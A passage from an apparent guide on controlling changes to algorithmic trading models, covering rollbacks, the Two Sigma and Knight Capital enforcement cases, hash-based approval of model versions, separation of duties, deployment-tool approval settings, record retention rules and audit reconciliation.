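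Existing positions can make a rollback an immediate problem even when the data and market are unchanged. For example, the retrained model with a = +0.03 builds up €30 million of short positions after a 2% market fall, while the earlier version would hold €50 million of long positions in the same conditions. An immediate rollback would send €80 million of buy orders. These would cost €24,000 at 3 basis points, and probably much more if the fund rushed them into a falling market. It is usually better to stop new trades first, then check the old version and move to its positions gradually.

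### What to approve and rehearse in advance

A firm can review a rollback to a specific version before it needs one. This fits the requirement for prior review better than a standing approval for future retraining, because the exact version already exists. The reviewer can't know what the market or the firm's positions will be on the day, so the approval should include conditions. For the fund, the conditions might be that version 14 runs correctly on the current data feeds and trades no more than €5 million an hour until it reaches its target positions.

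The same document should name the people who may cut exposure or stop trading, with deputies for every trading hour, and the person who may approve a restart. It should also specify when technical staff must disconnect a faulty system. The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance on this, and its system kept sending orders while staff searched for the fault.

RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their business continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down algorithms. They must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Testing the fund's rollback once a year is not enough, because the fund may release four versions a year. The fund should rehearse the rollback in the test environment before each release, using that day's data and a copy of its actual positions. If it ran the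 old version and the simpler model in shadow every day, it would find out sooner if a data change had broken either.

Rehearsals need care too. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate automatic quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm then added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist.

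## Making sure only approved versions can trade

An approval offers little protection if someone can change the model afterwards. At Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades on the forecasts of computer models, an employee made unapproved changes to live models for 21 months, according to an order that the SEC (2025) announced on 16 January 2025. Two Sigma settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

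### The Two Sigma case

According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma had a written approval procedure for new models and a shorter one for changes to existing models, depending on a "smallness" threshold. The firm kept model code in a protected file, but it stored the large parameter sets of some machine-learning models in a separate database, celFS, which many employees could write to. Anyone with that access could change how a live model traded without touching its code or asking for approval.

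| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 or earlier | Employees recognise the vulnerability and warn about it. |
| November 2021 | A modeller starts making unapproved changes to live models. |
| May 2022 | Someone overwrites parameters by accident. |
| June 2022 | The firm starts to require a ticket, a written request, for parameter changes. Engineers carry out the requests without reviewing them. |
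| August 2023 | The unapproved changes end, after affecting 14 live models. The firm addresses the vulnerability. |

Some funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, and others lost about $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. An alarm triggered only by losses would have missed the funds that gained, even though they were also trading on strategies that nobody had approved.

Both Two Sigma companies paid penalties of $45 million each. The $90 million total covered the weak model controls and a separate charge that the firm's separation agreements discouraged whistleblowers. The SEC brought the case without a specific rule on model approval, relying on the general duties that investment advisers owe their clients and on the requirement to have reasonable compliance policies.

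In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller, over changes he made to his models. The SEC alleges that the changes made the models effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while Wu told the firm that their forecasts were unique (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025).

Copying a forecast changes a fund's risk even if the forecast is good. Suppose a fund adds up ten uncorrelated forecasts, each with a variance of 1. The total has a variance of 10, and each forecast accounts for a tenth of it. If one model starts to copy another, the copied forecast counts double and contributes 2² = 4. The total variance rises to 8 + 4 = 12, and a third of it comes from the copied forecast.

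Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against Wu. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that his changes helped him earn about $23 million for one year, and that he made more changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm found out. The charges are only allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

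Wu had already given his account in a December 2023 court filing. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* quotes him blaming the losses on "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He also said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. The SEC's findings support his complaint about controls, though weak controls wouldn't excuse deceiving the firm. If his claim about common practice is true, the approval process was mostly a formality. A technical control would have prevented any researcher from changing a live model alone, whether or not this was common practice.

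### Why a written request is not an approval

Under the ticket rule of June 2022, one person requested a change in writing and an engineer carried it out. Nobody decided whether the model should trade with the new parameters, so the rule was not an approval gate, despite a slight resemblance. The unapproved changes continued for another 14 months.

Suppose a developer at the 500-share fund files a ticket that reads "set a to +0.03". An engineer can check that the number is in the right place and has the right sign. But whoever approves the change needs to know that the fund will now sell falling shares it used to buy, see evidence that this is a good idea, and have the authority to refuse.

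Tickets are still useful because they show who asked for what, and they make accidents less likely because fewer people edit the database directly. A firm that isn't sure whether its ticket process counts as approval can ask the people who handle tickets what would make them refuse one. If they mention only a missing field or a wrong file name, they are checking the paperwork without deciding whether the version should trade.

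### List everything that determines the policy

The first step towards a real control is a complete list of what makes the model trade as it does. For version 15 of the 500-share model, the list might be:

| Component | Contents |
|---|---|
| Program | The forecast, sizing rule and order-splitter, as built, with the versions of all software libraries |
| Parameters | a = −0.03, and the value of b |
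| Settings | The 4-basis-point threshold, €10,000 per basis point and the €200,000 cap |
| Inputs | The suppliers, and the exact definitions of past return and imbalance |
| Stored information | Anything the model retains between hours, with its formula and permitted range |

A language-model agent would also need its prompt, its memory file and the exact name of the underlying model.

At Two Sigma, this list would have included the parameters in celFS and shown that the protected file covered only part of each model. The list has to include everything the code refers to. An approved program can stay unchanged and still read a number from a database every minute, so that number belongs on the list too. Engineers can check for omissions by running the model on a computer that can reach only the listed components. If the model fails to start or makes different decisions, something is missing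 from the list.

### Hash the whole bundle

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number that works as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, and changing a single character in the file changes about half the bits in the hash. Finding two different files with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best general method, or around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

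The firm needs one hash for the whole bundle:

1. Save every component as a file in a fixed format.
2. Compute the hash of each file.
3. Write the file names and their hashes in a fixed order in another file, the manifest.
4. Compute the hash of the manifest.

If someone changes the parameter a from −0.03 to +0.03, the parameter file's hash changes, which changes a line of the manifest and therefore the hash of the bundle. The size of a model is no reason to leave its parameters out. A network with two million four-byte weights takes up 8 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in a fraction of a second.

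A hash identifies the exact contents of a file, not how the model behaves. Writing −0.030 instead of −0.03 changes the hash, although the model trades identically. The fixed format prevents many such false alarms, which would otherwise tempt staff to switch the check off. Training a neural network twice on the same data also often gives slightly different weights, because processors may add the numbers in a different order. A validator who repeats the training run will therefore often get a different hash. The repeat is still useful evidence, but the firm should release the file that the validators tested, not the one from the repeat.

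The hash also can't cover anything outside the firm. If a data supplier changes how it calculates imbalance without telling the firm, or a vendor replaces a language model but keeps its name, the bundle's hash stays the same. The firm has to find such changes by monitoring inputs and outputs.

### Attach the approval to the hash

The approver should sign a short record that contains the hash, the permitted use and an expiry date. The hash is needed because anyone who can rename a file could give another file the name "version 15". The record for version 15 would at first permit it to trade at 10% of normal size.

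A digital signature protects the approval record. The approver signs it with a secret key, ideally kept on a physical device. The trading system holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone alters the signed record, the check fails. Without signatures, anyone who can write to the approval database can approve models, which would repeat the celFS mistake in the system meant to fix it.

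At Two Sigma, changing a live model's parameters would have produced a new hash with no approval attached, so the modeller would have had to request another approval through at least the shorter procedure. Software, not the requester, should decide which procedure applies.

A standing approval can't include the hash of a version that doesn't exist yet, so for the fund's Saturday refit, the approver signs the hash of the training code together with the limits. The release system checks each new version against the limits and signs the new hash with its own key, adding a reference to the standing approval. For an online learner, the approved hash covers only the starting weights, so a separate program has to copy the current weights regularly and compare them with the limits.

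### Let only the release system write to production

Production storage holds the files that the live trading system loads. Only the release system, the program that moves approved versions into production, should be able to write there. The fund could set these access rights:

| User | Research storage | Candidate storage | Production storage | Sign approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Read and write | Read and add | Read | No |
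| Validator | Read | Read | Read | No |
| Approver | Read | Read | Read | Yes |
| Release system | None | Read | Read and add | Only under a standing approval |
| Trading system | None | None | Read | No |

"Add" means that a user can store a new version but cannot overwrite or delete an old one. These permissions would probably have kept the May 2022 accident from affecting trading, because a person without write access to production can't overwrite anything there, and a mistake in candidate storage only adds an unapproved file.

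In the EU, Article 18 of RTS 6 requires firms to limit the number of people with critical access rights and to monitor their access. Firms still need an emergency account because the release system may break at night. Two people should have to open the account together, and it should alert risk staff and close after about an hour. Copying a file into production through this account does not count as approval.

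### Make the trading system refuse unapproved versions

Access controls sometimes fail, for example when someone keeps an old permission after changing jobs or an administrator grants access in a hurry. The trading system should therefore check each version itself and run only those with a valid approval.

A separate program, the launcher, should check that a model is approved before starting it, because someone who alters a model could also remove a check inside it. The launcher reads the bundle into memory, computes its hash there, and checks the signature, the expiry date and the permitted use. It then starts the model from the same copy in memory, because someone could swap the file on disk after the check. The launcher also gives the model a temporary password for the order gateway, the program that applies the pre-trade controls. The gateway rejects orders without a valid password,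 so a copy of the model that a developer starts by hand can't trade.

This check would have prevented models from using the changed parameters in celFS, even if every employee had kept write access. The launcher would have computed the parameters' hash, found no approval for it, and refused to load them. The check has to run every time a model loads parameters, because a check only at the start of the day would miss a change made at noon.

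A refusal can leave the fund with open positions and no model to manage them, so the system should immediately alert the people authorized to decide what to do next. It should also keep local copies of the signed approvals so the fund can keep trading if the approval database fails.

The launcher can also keep a list of hashes it always refuses, a simple way to block the faulty candidates a firm plants to test its reviewers.

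### Keep the proposer from approving

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. The release system should reject an approval if the approver trained the candidate, edited any part of it or requested its release. At Two Sigma, the modeller could alter his own models without anyone's agreement. Under this rule, he would have needed a signature from someone who had no part in the change.

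The software has to check that the person who approves a change is different from the person who proposed it. It should treat a developer's ordinary and administrator accounts as the same person, and a coding agent working under a developer's account as that developer. Otherwise a developer could have an agent propose a change and then approve it as if reviewing someone else's work.

The rules need the same protection. An administrator who can add a name to the list of approvers can in effect approve anything. Any change to that list, the launcher or the release rules should require two people. This is awkward for a fund with five employees, but its risk officer or an outside validator could be the second person.

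### What an approved request can still hide

These controls make sure that the approved version is the one that trades, but not that the approver had accurate information about it. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Wu also secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. A hash would not reveal this. If a modeller builds the copied forecasts into a candidate from the start, describes them as unique and attaches misleading test results, the approver may sign, and the candidate will then pass every later check.

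The defence is to rely less on evidence from the requester. Validators should choose the test data and run the tests themselves. They should compare the candidate with the firm's other live models as well as its own previous version. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with those of another desk's model, the candidate is hardly unique, even if the requester claims it is. This comparison takes little work because the firm already has both sets of forecasts.

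Two people can also agree to deceive the firm, or one can steal the other's key. And no technical control makes managers act on a warning. Two Sigma took more than four years after the first warnings to make the repair. Restricting write access to a database is ordinary work for an engineering team, so the repair was probably late because the firm gave it low priority.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

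Knight Capital's runaway orders on 1 August 2012 followed a deployment error, not a secret change to a model. During a staged release that began on 27 July, a technician failed to copy the new code to the eighth server, which kept running the old code. The SEC found that no second technician reviewed the work and that no written procedure required one to do so. The function that sent the orders had been out of use since 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares, which removed the function's signal to stop, and had not retested the function.

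Knight's router produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or roughly 19,000 per order. The firm paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

A list of approved hashes might not have prevented Knight's failure. The eighth server ran the version Knight had been using all along, so its hash would probably have been on the list. The release system also needs to record which version each server should run, and from when. Before the market opened, each server would report the hash of the version it had loaded. Only the eighth server's hash would fail to match, and the firm could take that server out of service.

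This record also allows servers to differ when the firm plans it, as in the trial of version 15, when two hashes are correct at once, each on its own servers. When the trial ends, the firm has to withdraw approval of the version it isn't keeping, or a forgotten server could go on trading with it.

A mismatch should block the release automatically. Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about an error before the market opened at 9:30, starting at about 8:01. The messages named both the router and the old function. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

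The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a control would have helped whatever the cause, because it does not depend on which software version is running. If customers ask for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 2,000, the router should stop. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders.

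### Approval functions in deployment tools

Firms can buy some of these controls. A model registry stores each model version with its status, and a deployment tool copies versions to the computers that run them. Many of these products can require a person's approval before a release, but an administrator often has to turn this requirement on and decide what it covers.

On DataRobot, a platform for building and running machine-learning models, a firm's approval policies determine whether a reviewer has to approve a retrained model before it replaces the live one. DataRobot's *Retraining* lists triggers for automatic retraining that include a schedule, a fall in accuracy and data drift. By default, the new model becomes a "challenger" for comparison with the live version. The firm can instead have the platform only save the new model, or request a replacement as soon as the model exists, an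 option that DataRobot considers suitable for daily replacement.

Those policies have gaps too. According to DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow*, the platform requires approval only if the firm has enabled the workflow. With the workflow off and automatic replacement on, a drift alarm could lead to a new live model without anyone deciding to release it. A policy can also depend on a deployment's importance level, and according to DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*, the platform prompts the user who deploys a model to assign that level. A developer who rates a trading model as unimportant might therefore avoid a review. Having risk staff set the level, or applying the policy to every level, is safer.

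A request that nobody answers also needs a safe outcome. DataRobot lets a firm choose an automatic action for this case, such as cancelling a model replacement that nobody has reviewed within seven days. Cancelling is the right choice for a trading model, because automatic approval would give developers a reason to submit candidates while the approver is on holiday.

Dataiku, a competing platform, lets a firm set the rule separately for each group of servers. Its older guide, *Sign-off Scenario*, lists three settings: prevent the deployment of unapproved packages, warn the user and ask for confirmation, or always deploy without checking. Only the first is an approval gate, since the warning leaves the decision to the person who wants to deploy. Because each group has its own setting, a firm could block unapproved models on its main servers but forget the backup servers, and not notice until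 it needs them.

A firm can also write its own check. Dataiku's *Governance checks with multi envs* gives sample code that checks that a release has been signed off before it goes ahead. The sample has a space for an administrator's access key to the approval system. A firm should store that key outside the script, since anyone who could read the script might otherwise be able to use the key to change approvals.

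Changes to settings may need a separate rule. Devtron, a tool for releasing software, has separate approvals for deployments and configuration changes, and lets a firm choose how many approvals each request needs. If the 500-share fund required approval only for deployments, a developer could still lower the 4-basis-point threshold in a configuration file without approval. Devtron's *Approval Policy* explains that a policy can apply to selected release pipelines, all pipelines that match certain criteria, or everything. A list of selected pipelines is risky because someone may create a new pipeline and forget to add it.

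Domino, another model platform, does more to manage approvals after they are granted. Domino's *Approvals* describes checkpoints that have named approvers and can require certain evidence before anyone signs. An approval can also expire, and Domino revokes it automatically if the developers don't resolve a reviewer's findings by the due date. That suits a conditional approval, such as permission to trade for ten days while validation continues. But a model may keep running after its approval expires unless the firm makes its trading system check the approval status in Domino.

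Approval functions like these control only the releases that go through the tool. Someone who can copy files straight to a production server can bypass them, so the launcher's check is still necessary.

A firm can test the whole arrangement by disconnecting a live server from the market and trying to install an unapproved version by every available route: an ordinary release, a configuration change, an automatic retraining run, a request that times out and a direct copy by an administrator. Every attempt should fail. The firm should repeat the test after each upgrade of the tools, since upgrades can add new routes or reset old settings.

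## Approval records and how they are audited

Even if a firm blocks every unapproved release, a client who lost money or a regulator investigating an hour of unusual trading may ask years later why it let an approved model trade. By then the developer may have left, and the approver may remember little about one candidate among dozens. The approval record therefore has to be clear to someone who was not involved in the decision.

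### A completed record

The decision summary for version 15 of the 500-share model set out what the approver had to decide. The approval record includes that page, the decision, the people involved and what happened afterwards. The names and figures here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 2027-15-A, for version 15, bundle hash 7c41…e09b (the real record gives all 64 characters) |
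| What changed | a moves from −0.05 to −0.03, and b rises by 4%. Code, settings and suppliers stay the same. |
| Why | Forecast errors have exceeded their limit since August, and shares now rebound less after hourly falls. |
| Material? | Yes. The average total position falls by 23%, and the firm's limit for unreviewed changes is 10%. |
| Proposed by | Tom Adeyemi, head of the desk and model owner |
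| Trained and tested by | Marta Lindqvist, developer, with a coding agent that ran under her account |
| Validated by | Ines Caron, who recomputed the main results and supports a trial but not yet full size |
| Risk and compliance | Both consulted on 10 September. No objections. |
| Evidence | Test report, log of all three candidates, replay, shadow-run log. The record holds the hash of each file. |
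| Approver's reasons | "The gain is small and may be luck, but smaller positions also cut risk. I expect the worst losses in a long fall, because the model still buys." |
| Conditions | 10% of normal size, at most €1.5 million of positions, and a stop after a loss of €30,000 over five trading days |
| Approved by | Helen Brandt, chief operating officer, 13 September 2027, 15:40 UTC |
| First order | 14 September 2027, 08:00 UTC |
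| Approval lapses | 27 September 2027, 16:00 UTC, or earlier if the firm withdraws version 15 |
| Outcome | Last order on 27 September at 15:00 UTC. No limit breached. Record 2027-15-B covers the request for full size. |

The trading system should supply the hash and the times of the first and last orders, because values typed in by the developer show only what the developer believed. The approver should give the reasons in their own words, because a standard sentence copied into every record would not help an outside reader understand the particular decision.

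Every approval needs an end point, even if that is only when another version replaces the approved one. Otherwise a version approved in 2027 could still be trading in 2031, in market conditions in which nobody has tested it. The firm should also keep records of refusals, because a developer who is refused by one approver might take the same candidate to another, and a file containing only approvals would not show the first decision.

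### What the law requires firms to keep

The sample record goes well beyond the legal minimum in the EU and the UK. Article 5(7) of RTS 6 requires a firm to keep records of any material change to its algorithmic trading software, so that it can determine when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what its nature was. It does not require the firm to record the reason, the evidence, the conditions or an expiry date. Article 5(3) requires a firm's development and testing methods to cover record-keeping but leaves the contents of the records to the firm.

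The words "software" and "person" in Article 5(7) are hard to apply to machine learning. ESMA's list of change types includes retraining, so a firm would take a needless risk by relying on the argument that new parameters leave the software unchanged. If a coding agent edits the training code, the record must still name a person, and the best candidate is whoever started the agent and answers for its work. The record can also name the agent.

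RTS 6 sets no retention period for approval records. Its five-year period, in Article 28, covers only the order records of high-frequency firms. Other rules may set a period for a particular firm, but whatever its length, the period should start when the version stops trading. For example, a firm might approve a version in January 2027, use it until December 2029 and keep all its records for five years. If the period starts at approval, the firm can delete the approval record in January 2032, almost three years before it can delete the records of the last orders that the approval allowed.

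US recordkeeping rules apply to specific types of document, and model approvals are not one of those types. The main rule for brokers is SEC Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). Rule 204-2 covers investment advisers, including many fund managers (eCFR, *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*).

| Firm | Records likely to matter | Minimum period |
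|---|---|---|
| Broker | Business communications, including internal memos, and internal audit working papers | Three years |
| Broker | Compliance and supervisory manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Adviser | A memorandum of each order, internal audit working papers and written communications about advice or orders | Five years from the end of the financial year of the last entry |
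| Adviser | Compliance policies | Any policy in force within the past five years |

If a broker's risk officer agrees to a release by e-mail, the broker has to keep that e-mail for three years because it is an internal communication about the business. But the record-keeping rule doesn't require anyone to write the e-mail. It is less clear whether advisers have to keep such e-mails, because their rule covers communications about particular subjects, and an approval of new parameters may or may not count as a communication about advice.

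An adviser's order memorandum must identify the person who recommended the transaction and the person who placed the order. When a model chooses 4,000 positions a day, a reviewer learns very little from a name alone. The adviser could add the hash of the model version that produced the order, which a reviewer could use to find the approval record and everyone named in it.

### The annual self-assessment

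Once a year, a firm subject to RTS 6 has to check its own algorithmic trading and write a validation report. Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation covers the firm's algorithms and strategies, its business continuity arrangements, its overall compliance and its "approval framework", so the approval gate itself is part of the exercise. The work passes through several hands:

1. The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff, and tells compliance about any deficiencies.
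2. Internal audit, if the firm has one, audits the report.
3. Senior management approves it.
4. The firm fixes the deficiencies.

ESMA expects firms to state in the self-assessment whether they consider themselves compliant with each relevant article of RTS 6, and to explain why. If a firm leaves out a prescribed pre-trade control because it doesn't fit the strategy, it also justifies the omission there. ESMA asks national supervisors to look at how firms take their use of AI into account, although it acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. For the 500-share fund, this would mean listing what the forecasting model does, which models retrain themselves, and which tests a coding agent wrote.

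A useful entry admits what went wrong. The fund's entry for Article 11, on the review of material changes, might read:

> Compliance was partial in 2027. Fourteen versions traded that year, comprising versions 14 and 15 and 12 weekly refits under the standing approval. The refit of 13 February fell outside that approval because its positions had a correlation of 0.96 with version 14's, below the minimum of 0.97. The refit job missed this because it compared the refit with the previous week's version instead of version 14. The refit traded for five days without review. The job now reads the reference version from the signed approval.

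An entry that said only "compliant: the firm has a change policy" would answer whether a policy exists, but not whether anyone followed it.

Risk staff help set the limits for each release and then assess the approval framework they belong to. Internal audit is supposed to correct for this, but Article 9 requires its review only where the function exists, which leaves a weakness in small firms that lack one. A fund without internal audit could hire an outside auditor. The FCA found that some firms did, and that these audits often produced recommendations that the firms then tracked to completion.

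### What the FCA found in 2025

The FCA's August 2025 review is the best public evidence on how well these documents are kept. Self-assessments at the ten firms it covered were generally better than those in its 2018 review, and most firms had complete inventories of their algorithms. The best firms documented every stage of a deployment and had clear evidence that senior people had approved it.

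Several of the gaps would make an approval hard to reconstruct. Some firms had not clearly documented what counts as a material change, and some boards received no information about deployments. Some policies were out of date. Some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training, and some inventories did not list who could operate each algorithm. Poorly defined conformance-testing procedures sometimes led to poor test records.

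The FCA published no counts, so "some firms" could mean two or six. It also didn't report how many changes had gone live without approval. A firm couldn't have supplied that number if it had never compared its live versions with its approvals.

The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. It asked two of them for attestations, formal statements meant to make sure they would carry out improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request. As of that September reply, the FCA had made no further data requests since finishing the review.

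ESMA's 2024 exercise with national supervisors found a similar pattern in pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but practice varied widely and was not always robust. In *Mind the Gaps*, Deloitte argues that UK firms should consider ESMA's briefing too. Deloitte sells help with self-assessments, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the advice is reasonable because the UK and EU regimes grew out of the same text.

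### An audit, step by step

An auditor who starts from the approval file will find approvals. It is better to start from the orders:

1. List every version that traded. The order gateway should log the bundle hash with each order. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm behind an order, but an algorithm can have dozens of versions, so the algorithm's name isn't enough. One algorithm may also contain several models, and FMSB advises firms to keep a map of which models belong to which algorithm.
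2. Match each version to an approval. The hash has to agree, the approval has to predate the first order, and the last order has to come before the approval lapsed. The auditor also compares the size and markets traded with the conditions, and checks that the approver had the authority to sign on that date.
3. Rerun a sample of the tests from the archived code and data. The auditor should choose the sample and try to do this without the developers. If only the developers can make the tests run, a stranger can't reconstruct the decision.
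4. Interview approvers. An auditor can open one record and ask how the version was likely to lose money, then ask which candidates the approver last refused and why. A few conversations may reveal that an assistant has been using the approver's key, which no log would show.
5. Try to release an unapproved version in a test environment. The auditor should watch the attempt, and first check that the environment has the same release rules as the live system.
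6. Check the exceptions. For urgent approvals, the auditor looks for postponed checks that nobody completed. For standing approvals, the auditor recalculates every limit for every release, which is how the fund would have found its February mistake.

The matching step usually produces some false alarms. A version may appear unapproved because its approval record was lost, and an order may appear to have been placed just before approval because two clocks were out of sync. Each case still needs a written explanation. An approved version that never traded is also worth checking, in case a different file went live in its place.

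### Why a sample can miss unapproved changes

Auditors often check a sample of changes because reading all of them would take too long. Suppose a bank made 1,000 changes in a year, 10 of them without approval, and the auditor draws 50 at random. The sample misses all 10 if each of them lies among the 950 changes that the auditor didn't draw:

chance of missing all 10 = 950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.60

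The auditor therefore finds at least one only about 40% of the time.

| Changes sampled | Chance of finding at least one of 10 | Chance of finding a single one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 65% | 10% |
| 258 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

If an auditor checks a random sample of 50 out of 1,000 changes and finds that all 50 were approved, that is only weak evidence that the rest were too. Even if 56 of the 1,000 lacked approval, there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of them.

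These odds apply only if the auditor samples from a list of changes that were actually made. An auditor who samples from the approval file will never find an unapproved change, however large the sample, because such a change has no entry there. Comparing the parameters used in trading with the approvals on file would also have exposed the secret changes at Two Sigma.

Reconciliation compares every version that traded with the approvals on file, so auditors don't need to sample to find unapproved versions. If the logs are complete, it finds all of them. A computer can match 1,000 hashes in well under a second, so a firm can run the check each night and report any unapproved version the next morning instead of waiting for the annual audit.

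Reconciliation doesn't show whether an approval was sound, so it is still useful for an auditor to reread the evidence for a sample of changes. At half a day each, rereading it for 1,000 changes would take 500 days. The auditor can catch more bad reviews by choosing which changes to read. If 8 of 10 badly reviewed changes were among the year's 60 urgent ones, reading all 60 would cover those 8, whereas 60 drawn at random from the 1,000 would include 0.6 of the 10 on average. Approvals signed within minutes and changes just below the materiality limit are also worth checking. The auditor should add a small random sample so that developers can't predict which changes will go unchecked.

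### What makes a log trustworthy

The reconciliation depends on complete logs. If the logs are missing a random 5% of the versions that traded, the chance that all 10 unapproved versions appear in them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance could be much lower if someone deleted entries to hide a change, because those deletions would not be random.

The people whose work the log records should not be able to edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering entry 500 breaks the link to entry 501. An administrator who controls the whole log could still hide an edit by recalculating every later hash. If the firm sends the latest hash to its outside auditor every evening, anyone who later rewrites that day's entries will produce a hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy.

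SEC Rule 17a-4 gives US brokers a similar choice. Their electronic systems must either store records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion that allows the firm to recreate the original. The SEC explained that the second option would let many brokers use their ordinary business systems. Rule 204-2 is less strict for advisers, who need procedures that reasonably protect electronic records from loss, alteration or destruction.

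Both of the broker's options protect an entry only after someone has written it, so the firm needs outside records to detect false or missing entries. RTS 6 already requires firms to reconcile their own trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and clearing members. Exchange records show that an order arrived, though not which version of a model sent it. If the exchange has 38 orders that are missing from the gateway's log, something traded without passing through the gateway, and the auditor should find out what it was before trusting the rest of the log.

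### Recording a model too large to describe

The whole change to the 500-share model can fit on one line of the approval record. An entry such as "refitted on data to August" for a network with two million weights gives almost no information about how its trading changed.

FMSB suggests that firms consider supporting their documentation with access to the source code. The documents should still let someone unfamiliar with the model understand its purpose, how it works, its limitations and assumptions, and how the firm validated it, but they don't have to be detailed enough to rebuild the model without the code. This is sensible for models that change often, because developers would otherwise have to keep rewriting long descriptions. FMSB lets firms consider confidentiality when deciding how much to write down, and a firm can limit who sees the code.

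For a neural network, the archive must also include the parameters, settings, software libraries and data, in a form that still runs. The fund needs little storage for this, since two years of hourly data for 500 shares come to about 2 million rows, which fit in less than 100 megabytes. Full order-book data can be thousands of times larger, so a firm may have to keep only the periods it used for testing.

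The written part of the approval record can describe the network's behaviour, for example that it buys after sharp price falls unless few orders are waiting. It can also list 20 market situations with the position that the approved version took in each. To test the archive, someone can restore an old version on a current computer once a year, feed it the 20 situations and compare its positions with those in the record. Small differences may come from newer hardware, but a long position where the record shows a short one, or the reverse, means that the archive no longer contains the version that was approved.

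A firm may be unable to restore a trading agent built on a supplier's language model, because the supplier can withdraw the model and the firm has no copy of the weights. ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to give a firm continuing access to data, test documents and records, but that doesn't guarantee that an old model will still run in five years. The firm should therefore save the agent's full inputs and outputs as it trades, along with each version of its prompt and memory. With only these records, an auditor could see what the agent did but could not test what it would have done in other situations.
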